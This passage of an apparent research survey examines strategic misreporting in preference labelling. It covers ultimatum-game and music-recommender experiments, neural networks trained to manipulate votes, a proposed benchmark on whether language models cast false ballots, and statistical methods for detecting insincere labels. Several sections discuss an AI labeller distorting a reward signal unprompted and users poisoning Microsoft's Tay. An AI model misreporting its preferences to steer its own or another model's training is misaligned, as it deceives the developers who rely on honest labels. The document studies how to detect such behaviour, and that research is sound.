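The training group might have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would learn to make them generous ones in the later session, where bonuses were three times as large. A second experiment, with 339 people, therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the participants who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than the control group did, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

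Participants lost very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Each earned a bonus of 5% of her share in one randomly drawn round, so somebody who rejected every offer of $1 to $3 gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might put their own earnings first if more were at stake. But labellers often lose nothing by giving a false preference label, so the result may still apply to labelling.

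*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Again, people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The change in their behaviour persisted when they played again later, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

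A purely strategic player would have gone back to her usual choices, since she no longer had a system to influence. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Thinking about what an AI should learn may also have changed participants' views of what is fair, in which case their later choices were sincere. Either way, a developer can't count on restoring people's usual behaviour by telling them that their choices no longer influence the system.

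In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three further experiments in which the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would make offers to this AI in a later session, so they would gain if it accepted low ones. They could have taught it to do so by accepting low offers themselves, which would also have earned them more immediately, but they still rejected unfair offers. The researchers infer that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

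If so, a strategyproof rule may have little effect on people who follow a norm, such as never rewarding an unfair offer, without calculating what they gain. But the participants may have been deliberately pursuing a different goal. Anyone who wants AI systems to refuse unfair deals has a reason to reject unfair offers, even at their own expense.

The experiments don't establish how far people were trying to influence the AI's later behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, the picture of a webcam may have made the training groups feel watched, and people who feel watched may try to look fair. Treiman and colleagues also didn't tell those participants how the AI would learn from them. For the 2024 paper, the researchers didn't ask about motives, according to Washington University in St. Louis, which quotes Kool as cautioning that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

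The participants also did not clearly misreport anything, because nobody had asked them a question to which they could give an insincere answer. The training group's choices would mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary bargaining, but they may be better evidence than the control group's choices of how an AI ought to treat people.

### Users who shape their recommendations

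People who use a recommendation system have a more obvious reason to influence it, because it decides what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish a naive user from a strategic one. Let $U(Z_t,B_t)$ be what a user gets out of responding to recommendation $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$, such as listening for a minute and clicking "like". The two users solve different problems:

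$$\text{naive: }\max_{B_t}U(Z_t,B_t)\qquad\qquad\text{strategic: }\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the user's rule for responding to recommendations, and the expectation depends on how she thinks the algorithm works. A naive user who enjoys cat videos watches one when it is recommended, while a strategic user who also enjoys them may skip it because she fears that watching it will fill her feed with cat videos. The naive user's behaviour doesn't depend on her beliefs about the algorithm or on how many recommendations are still to come, so an experimenter can detect strategic behaviour by changing either.

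Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed 657 of them after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's music taste. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. Everyone's songs were actually drawn at random from the same pool, so differences between the groups couldn't be due to the songs.

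| What participants heard | Compared with | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No information | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time matters more | No information | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Recommendations will follow | A study of general taste | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

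Participants who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the abstract gives 1.9.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't merely doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who expected recommendations clicked the player's other buttons, such as pause, more often, even though nobody had mentioned those buttons. The message about listening time didn't mention likes either, but people who read it gave fewer likes. They may have assumed from experience that music services normally learn from likes.

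One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If participants used likes to influence their recommendations, information about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people who expected recommendations relied on likes regardless of what the researchers told them, because likes had worked for them elsewhere. Participants may also have been trying to be helpful by using whichever signal the researchers had called informative.

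Listening time is a harder test because it takes effort to change. To teach the algorithm her taste, a user has to stay with songs she wants more of and leave the others early. Participants who had heard that listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The clear effects of the information were on clicks, which take almost no effort and are also how people give preference labels.

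The experiment counted how often people used the buttons, so it shows that they adapted their feedback but not that they lied. A participant who normally listens without clicking may start to mark her favourites when she learns that the algorithm uses likes. Her additional likes are then all true, and they give the algorithm more information about her taste.

The survey after the experiment is better evidence of misleading feedback. Nearly half the participants said they strategised on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and gave examples of both. Asking this of people who had just spent ten minutes teaching a music player their taste probably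 raised the number who said yes.

Frequent users of music services gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes when promised recommendations, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. This fits the idea that people put in more effort when they have more to gain, though frequent users also know the buttons better. The researchers had planned to compare TikTok users with everyone else, but they accidentally left the question about TikTok use out of the survey and used this comparison instead. They had also expected younger people to be more strategic, but found no consistent difference between those under and over 35.

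### From experiments to labelling projects

Participants in Treiman and colleagues' experiments changed their choices when training an AI for strangers, even though they had no selfish motive. This is relevant to labelling because one labeller among thousands has little selfish reason to misreport, whereas a user who misleads a recommendation system mainly changes her own feed.

The participants in these experiments were paid online, as many labellers are, but none compared outputs for a reward model. Ordinary labelling jobs have no control group, because contractors know, or can easily guess, that their choices will train a system. Any effect of this knowledge is therefore already in the data. To measure it, a developer would have to give the same pairs of outputs to people who believe their answers will be used for something else, such as a survey of readers' tastes.

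Users also deliberately manipulated Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users were intentionally training it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic. Users who wanted a racist chatbot were steering it towards behaviour they preferred, while those who wanted to embarrass Microsoft were poisoning it. They taught it through conversation, so there were no preference labels to falsify, but the case shows that strangers will put effort into corrupting a system for no pay. The large gains in rank that Fleisig and colleagues found on Arena data came from simulated votes, so they are evidence of what such people could achieve with ratings, but not that anyone has tried.

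### Neural networks that learn to manipulate votes

To manipulate a vote, a voter has to work out which false ballot would help. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, tested whether neural networks could learn to do this without seeing everyone else's ballot. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes on eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, and each network received one of six kinds of partial information about the election.

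Compared with the other rules, the Borda count was easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, was hard. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) gives a stronger summary of the research, in which large enough networks learned to manipulate every rule examined, even when their only information was which candidate in each pair had a majority.

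Both findings are relevant to pooled reward models because the Bradley–Terry fit is linked to the Borda count. Pairwise majorities are also much easier to obtain than a full set of ballots, since anyone with a preference dataset can compute them for any pair with enough labels. But the researchers trained these networks specifically to profit from false ballots, so the results show that the skill can be learned, not how a model with other training would vote.

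### A benchmark for language models as voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a test for general-purpose language models. Each test item is an election with five voters and three to five options. The model plays one of the voters. Its prompt contains the ranking it should treat as its true preference, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then works out the winner for every ballot the model could submit (at most 120) and compares the model's choice with the alternatives.

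In the earlier election with Ana, Ben and Cleo, for example, B wins under the Borda count if Ana honestly ranks the replies A, B, C, D. She can do better only by making A win. If ties go to the earlier letter, five of her 24 possible ballots do this, so she would succeed 21% of the time by choosing at random. If ties go against A, only the ballot A, D, C, B works, and her chance falls to 4%. The prompt therefore has to include the tie-breaking order.

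The benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting. In half of the elections, the model's voter can gain from a false ballot. The table gives the benchmark's five measures, with the results of three simple programs: one that always votes honestly, one that picks a ballot at random, and one that casts a false ballot only when it helps.

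| Measure | What it counts | Always honest | Random | Perfect manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation discovery | False ballots that bring a preferred winner, where one is possible | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Optimal manipulation | Ballots that bring the best winner within reach, where lying can help | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Near miss | False ballots that gain nothing, where lying could have helped | 0% | 71% | 0% |
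| False manipulation | False ballots where no lie can help | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Invalid ballots | Answers that the program can't read as a ballot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the only results in the paper. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to collect 9,600 answers from four language models, using four prompts with each, but they report no answers from any language model. They also say they found no peer-reviewed study that measures these rates for language models on this task.

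The random baseline matters for interpreting any future results because it varies by voting rule. Random ballots succeed about 30% of the time under instant-runoff voting but only 13% of the time under the Borda count. A model that found a profitable lie in 30% of cases would do no better than chance under the first rule but more than twice as well as chance under the second. Success rates also don't show how much damage the unsuccessful lies do. Random ballots are profitable lies 22% of the time, but they improve the winner by an average of only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, because many of the others make the result worse. The benchmark counts these failures as near misses, no matter how much worse they make the result.

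The measure of false manipulation may also count harmless differences as strategy. Under plurality voting only the first place counts, so with five options, each possible vote corresponds to 24 of the 120 rankings. If a model keeps its favourite in first place but swaps its last two options, the benchmark records a false manipulation. In approval voting, where voters mark every option they find acceptable, the benchmark treats a ballot as sincere only if it approves the top half of the ranking, rounded up, which is three options out of five. A voter who honestly marks only two because she finds only her top two acceptable would have her ballot counted as false.

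### Ability and tendency

A language model might be good at finding false ballots that benefit it but never cast one unless asked. The benchmark's four prompts mostly measure the ability to find such ballots, not the tendency to cast them unasked. One tells the model to get the best winner it can, and another asks it to do the same as an expert in voting theory. A third tells it to vote according to its true ranking, so a false ballot there would be disobedience or a mistake. The fourth comes closest to leaving the choice to the model, but it pushes the model towards honesty by reminding it that honest voting matters before asking for a ballot. No prompt simply gives the model its ranking and asks it to vote.

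The model also has no stake of its own in the result, because the prompt assigns its "true" preferences. If it misreports them in a way that gets a better result under the assigned ranking, it shows that it can vote strategically on someone's behalf. An AI labeller that distorted a reward signal unprompted would have to favour a result that nobody had assigned to it.

A model that can report strategically can cause trouble even if it has no motive to, because a person with a motive can use it. Holliday and colleagues point out that people may use a neural network to help them manipulate an election. Similarly, a contractor with a leaked tally could ask a chatbot which labels would most help the replies she favours, without needing to understand the Borda count herself. The benchmark matches this use fairly well, except that it gives the model all the other ballots and asks for a ranking instead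 of thousands of pairwise labels.

Measuring the tendency would require an experiment more like Treiman and colleagues'. A researcher could choose a topic on which a model has a stable leaning, such as a preference for cautious replies, and ask it which of two replies is more accurate. In half the trials, the researcher would tell the model that its labels will train another model. The researcher would not mention strategy or honesty in any trial. If the model favoured cautious replies more often when told about the training, the difference would count as misreporting.

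The comparison would need a further control, because models' votes can change for trivial reasons. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which language models' votes were sensitive to the order of the options, the persona in the prompt, the voting method and the amount of randomness in the output. Adding a sentence about training could therefore change the labels regardless of what the sentence means. The other half of the trials should include a harmless sentence of similar length, for example that the labels will be archived and not used for training.

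## Telling strategic from sincere labels in a dataset

Researchers can test for strategic misreporting by telling some labellers that their labels will train a model and others that they won't, but this requires collecting new labels. In a finished dataset, strategic labels may look exactly like those of an honest person with different preferences.

### Two labellers with the same labels

Ana, from the earlier examples, has true weights of (1, 0) on directness and risk coverage but labels as if they were (1, −1). Ruth dislikes risk warnings, so her true weights are (1, −1), and she labels honestly.

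When choosing between the earlier balanced reply, with features (1/2, 1/2), and the blunt reply, with features (3/4, 0), each woman picks the blunt one 68% of the time. If Ana were honest, she would pick it 56% of the time.

The match holds for every other pair too, because a labeller who misreports in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model labels exactly as a sincere person with her false weights would. Any set of labels is equally probable from Ana and from Ruth, so by Bayes' theorem the labels can't change the odds between them. A developer who starts out thinking that one in ten people who label this way is misreporting should still think so after a million labels.

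Telling strategic from sincere labels is what statisticians call an identification problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns that into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is only one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So a person's behaviour alone, even if known perfectly, is not enough to determine what she wants.

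Choosing the simplest explanation of the labels doesn't help a developer tell strategic ones from sincere ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include degenerate ones, such as that a person wants exactly whatever she does. For labels, this would mean that everyone is sincere. They also show that a sensible account of what a person wants has an about equally simple alternative, in which she wants the opposite and systematically acts against it. To rule such accounts out, a developer has to assume something about how people turn their wishes into labels.

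Ana is hard to catch partly because she lies consistently. A labeller who lies on only one topic may produce labels that no single set of weights fits, but so may a sincere labeller whose opinions depend on something missing from the features.

### Changing what matters only to a strategic labeller

Suppose the developer switches to a rule under which Ana can't gain by misreporting, and she and Ruth both understand and believe this. Ana then has no reason to pick the blunt reply more than 56% of the time, while Ruth still picks it 68% of the time. With about 270 labels from Ana under each rule, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting the change in her labels. But if the new rule rewards the same lie as the old one, her labels will stay the same.

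The developer could instead change the stakes by training on one batch of labels and archiving another. But people may also take less care when nothing depends on their answers. Suppose Ana is honest in the archived batch, while Ruth is only about a third as attentive and otherwise picks at random.

| Share of labels | Training batch, both women | Archived batch, Ana | Archived batch, Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
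| For the blunt reply over the balanced one | 68% | 56% | 56% |
| For a reply with one more unit of directness | 73% | 73% | 58% |
| For a reply with one more unit of risk coverage | 27% | 50% | 42% |

The developer can tell Ana from Ruth using pairs that differ only in directness, but not using comparisons between the blunt and balanced replies. Ana never misreported her taste for directness, whereas carelessness pulls all of Ruth's answers towards 50%. The developer therefore needs some pairs on which a strategic labeller would have no reason to lie.

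The developer can also show each labeller a small random sample of the other labellers' real labels. Some samples will lean towards A by chance, so the developer doesn't have to invent a tally. A labeller who follows the crowd will pick A more often when her sample leans that way. One who lies only when her side is losing, like the labeller in the job question, will mark B instead. Like the clerical-error test, this design misses a labeller who marks B whatever the others do.

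A developer can also look for evidence of preferences outside the labelling task. It could interview Ana, or check which replies she chooses when she asks a chatbot for advice herself. If she regularly asks it to list the risks, her apparent dislike of risk warnings becomes doubtful. That wouldn't prove she misreported, since people may want something for themselves that they wouldn't want for everyone, and the music-player experiment suggests that people adapt their ordinary feedback too. All these designs assume that a labeller's real preferences stay the same across settings.

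### How election researchers estimate strategic voting

Researchers who study elections have the same problem, because a ballot doesn't reveal which candidate the voter liked best. Kawai and Watanabe addressed it in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013) with data from Japanese general elections, in which many districts vote at once and each district contains several municipalities.

Their working paper of the same title, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), illustrates the idea with two liberal municipalities, one in a liberal district and the other in a conservative one. Each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everybody votes sincerely, the two municipalities should vote alike. But strategic voters in the conservative district may think that the liberal has no chance there and switch to the centrist. The estimate has three steps:

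1. Work out what a vote rules out. A vote for the centrist doesn't mean that the voter likes the centrist best, but it does mean that she doesn't like the centrist least, because nobody gains by voting for their last choice.
2. Compare municipalities within a district. They have the same candidates and, by assumption, the same beliefs about who can win, so differences between their votes reveal how preferences vary with things like age and income.
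3. Use those preferences to predict how each municipality would vote sincerely. Systematic departures from the prediction that vary between districts indicate strategic voting.

The method gives ranges because different beliefs about who can win lead to different results. Kawai and Watanabe estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters are strategic, meaning that they vote as though their vote will decide the election. A strategic voter often still votes for her favourite. Only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone else, which the researchers call misaligned voting. (The abstract's wording makes this a share of strategic voters, but the working paper used the same wording for a share of all voters.) Earlier studies called misaligned votes "strategic voting" and put them at 3% to 17%.

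Misaligned voting is the closest equivalent of a strategic misreport, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for labelling. A few misaligned votes can still change an election's results. By the working paper's estimates, which the published version replaced, one party would have won at least 20 fewer of the 175 seats if everyone had voted sincerely, because many contests were close.

A developer could copy the design by assigning similar labellers to projects where different views predominate. But contractors, unlike voters, who can read polls, rarely know what the other labellers on a project think. The first step also fails for a pooled reward model. Under the Borda count, a labeller may gain by marking her least favourite reply above a close rival to her favourite, as Ana did with D and B, or by marking a compromise above her favourite. A single label is therefore consistent with almost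 any preferences she might have.

The working paper also describes a result by Degan and Merlo, who make no assumption about how voters' preferences relate to their characteristics. Without such an assumption, a researcher needs somebody's votes from at least two elections to show that she voted insincerely. Likewise, a developer can't show that a labeller was insincere from her answers under one rule and one set of stakes without assuming something about what people like her want.

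### A test for when the stakes are known

Detection is easier if the developer knows what each labeller stands to gain. In peer assessment, for example, students rank one another's homework, and each wants her own to finish high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, designed a test for this situation:

1. For each student, calculate where her own work finishes given the ranking she submitted, compared with where it would finish on average if she ranked the others at random.
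2. Add up these differences over all students.
3. Shuffle who wrote what, without making anyone the author of a piece she reviewed, and repeat the calculation many times.
4. Conclude that there is manipulation if the real total favours the authors more than at least 95% of the shuffled totals do.

If everyone is honest, the real authorship should look like any other shuffle, so the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time under any aggregation rule. This holds only if students review randomly assigned work and their honest opinions don't depend on what they wrote.

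To see how often the test catches real manipulation, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 graduate students play a ranking game scored by the Borda count and told them to manipulate their rankings. By the fourth round, nearly all were putting their closest competitors at the bottom. With an honest ranking for comparison, the test detected manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials in each of the first four rounds. Without it, the rate was 1% to 17%, even though almost everyone was manipulating.

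The test did poorly without the honest ranking because it is designed to detect lies that succeed. The students had chosen lies that would work against honest opponents, and these don't necessarily work when everyone else is lying too. In the fifth round, the students knew they were playing against each other, and the detection rate was below 10% with or without the honest ranking. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low rate to an unlucky assignment of reviewers.

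The closest match in preference labelling is a leaderboard on which a company's staff vote on comparisons that include their own model. The test could check whether their votes help that model more than they would help a randomly chosen one. It works less well for AI labellers that judge the outputs of several models, because a model may sincerely prefer its own writing style. For contractors, the developer usually has no list of which outcome each one wants. Even where the test works, it shows only that somebody in the group is manipulating.

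### What reliability models measure

Developers more often rely on statistical models that estimate how trustworthy each labeller is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) describes one such method. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden true answer, which may be a tie. For each labeller, it estimates how likely she is to give each possible answer, depending on which answer is true. It alternates between inferring the true answers from the labels and updating these probabilities. A labeller's reliability is her average probability of giving the true answer, and comparisons on which reliable labellers agree count for more in training.

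This can improve a dataset with many careless labels. In most of Huang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way beat those trained on a simple vote. But the method measures agreement with an inferred consensus, so Ana and Ruth would get the same score. Labellers can also score low because they labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, as was the case for most of those with reliability below 0.4 in one dataset.

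When labellers disagree, the method can completely misinterpret a sincere minority's votes. Suppose a dataset contains only questions like the job question, and seven labellers always prefer the blunter reply while three always prefer the more cautious one. The labels fit perfectly if the seven are always right and the three always wrong. Under this explanation, the three get a reliability of zero, and the algorithm counts each of their votes for caution as evidence that the blunt reply is better. The opposite explanation, in which the seven are always wrong, fits the labels equally well, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image. Algorithms of this type normally arrive at the first explanation because they start from a majority vote.

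Huang and colleagues' method also removes many contested comparisons, because it classes them as ties, which drop out of the training data. It classed 29% and 32% of pairs as ties in their two datasets, while a simple vote classed about 12% as ties in each. These ties probably include a disproportionate share of the disputes on which people have most reason to misreport, but also of those on which people sincerely disagree.

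*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a model that estimates a separate set of true answers for each group of labellers. A conservative labeller's answer that matches those of other conservatives is then not treated as an error just because liberals outnumber them. In tests on simulated labellers, 80% from one group and 20% from another, standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more, while the new model still recovered most of them. Its estimates of each labeller's reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard model.

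The developer has to know each labeller's group, and somebody who disagrees with her group still looks unreliable. The simulated bad labellers answered at random, but a group of strategic labellers who tell the same lie would look like a group with a shared opinion.

### Repeated questions and explained variance

Asking people the same question twice detects answers given without an opinion, but a strategic labeller can repeat her lie. Repeating the question also tests for strategy if the developer changes the rule or the stakes in between.

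Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for disagreement across a whole dataset. Instead of one score, their reward model gives each output a range of scores, for instance a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$. The spread represents everything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, and it doesn't disappear as the dataset grows. The share of variation that the outputs themselves explain is

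$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The explained variance was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected that the data mixed two questions without being given that information. However, a single score means little by itself because it depends on the version of the method. A variant with a more flexible distribution gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so 0.53 was the score for the combined labels in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other.

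An idealised calculation shows how misreporting could affect this measure. Suppose directness and risk coverage vary independently and by the same amount across replies. Half the labellers have Ana's weights, (1, 0), and half have Ben's, (0, 1).

| What Ana's half reports | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Their true weights, (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| A false dislike of risk warnings, (1, −1) | 0.17 |
| Ben's weights, (0, 1) | 1.00 |

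If half the labellers pretend to dislike risk warnings, the dataset looks more divided, just as it would if they sincerely disliked them, as Ruth does. But if a bonus for agreement leads Ana's half of the labellers to copy Ben's half, the explained variance reaches its maximum and the dataset looks perfect, even though half the labels are insincere.

The spread is still useful for finding replies that a person should look at. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used it to score each reply near the bottom of its range. When they did this with the more flexible version, the reward model preferred the harmful reply on 13% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. But a rule that avoids disputed replies lets a strategic minority block a reply by disputing it.

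### Removing sincere minorities

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers think A is more helpful and 40 think B is, but five of the 60 mark B to influence the chatbot. The recorded split is 55–45, which is five points off. If the five's labels look the same as those of sincere B supporters, a filter that removes 80% of the five will also remove 80% of the 40. That leaves 55 labels for A and nine for B, so A's share rises to 86%. The filter raises the error from five points to 26 and removes eight sincere labellers for each strategic one.

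Real filters are less extreme, but tests on known cases show a similar pattern. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of removing spammers, people who answer without doing the task. In one dataset, 123 people rated conversations for safety, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work, and 40 were spammers. Separate quality checks had already identified the spammers, so the researchers could tell whether the people each filter removed were among them.

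The filters were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers further from those of the genuine participants. Filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, because most spammers' answers had much the same distribution as everyone else's. The few spammers who stood out mostly repeated the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to detect random answers.

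Strategic labellers should be harder to find than spammers, since they do the task and choose their answers carefully. Wrongly identifying someone as strategic can harm that person as well as the data. A contractor may lose work, and a member of a public panel with authority over the system loses her vote if she is removed.

A developer can sometimes correct the total without knowing who misreported. Suppose an experiment that varies the stakes shows that a ninth of the people who mark B would mark A if their labels didn't affect the chatbot. The developer can then move five of the 45 B labels to A, which restores the 60–40 split. This works only if the experiment's figure applies to the rest of the data. Strategic labellers who learn about the correction also have a reason to misreport more, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment from time to time.

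### What a dataset should record

The tests described above require information that a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply don't provide.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous ID for each labeller, kept across batches | Comparing one person's labels under different conditions |
| The time of each label and the order of the two replies | Finding position habits and reactions to earlier labels |
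| The exact question, the guidelines and any other labels on the screen | Deciding what a sincere answer was, and testing for responses to the pool |
| The aggregation rule, the payment rule and what labellers knew of them | Working out which lies would have paid |
| How the developer assigned pairs, and whether at random | Shuffling tests like that of Stelmakh and colleagues |
| Repeated and reworded items | Separating strategy from the lack of a stable opinion |
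| Labels that the developer removed, and why | Checking whether filters removed spammers or dissenters |

Some public datasets lack even the most basic of these records, the labeller's ID. PRISM and MultiPref both include IDs, and MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, also records how confident the labellers were. HelpSteer2 has no IDs, and Huang and colleagues write that many open preference datasets lack them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF data as consisting of a conversation, two possible final replies and a label. But HH-RLHF keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate, so a user can tell which question the labeller was answering.

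HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. Their "6 annotators" are six positions, and each may contain labels from several people. They found consistent differences between the positions, and their method still improved the trained models. But a manipulator's labels could be scattered across all six positions, in which case no test of individuals would find them.

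Information about misconduct is rarer still. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that were available, had several answers to each question and included the answers of known spammers. Other projects had often lost the spammers' answers by the time the researchers asked for them. As far as these searches show, no similar collection exists for strategic labellers in preference data, so anyone building a detector would have to test it on simulated misreports or pay people to misreport deliberately.
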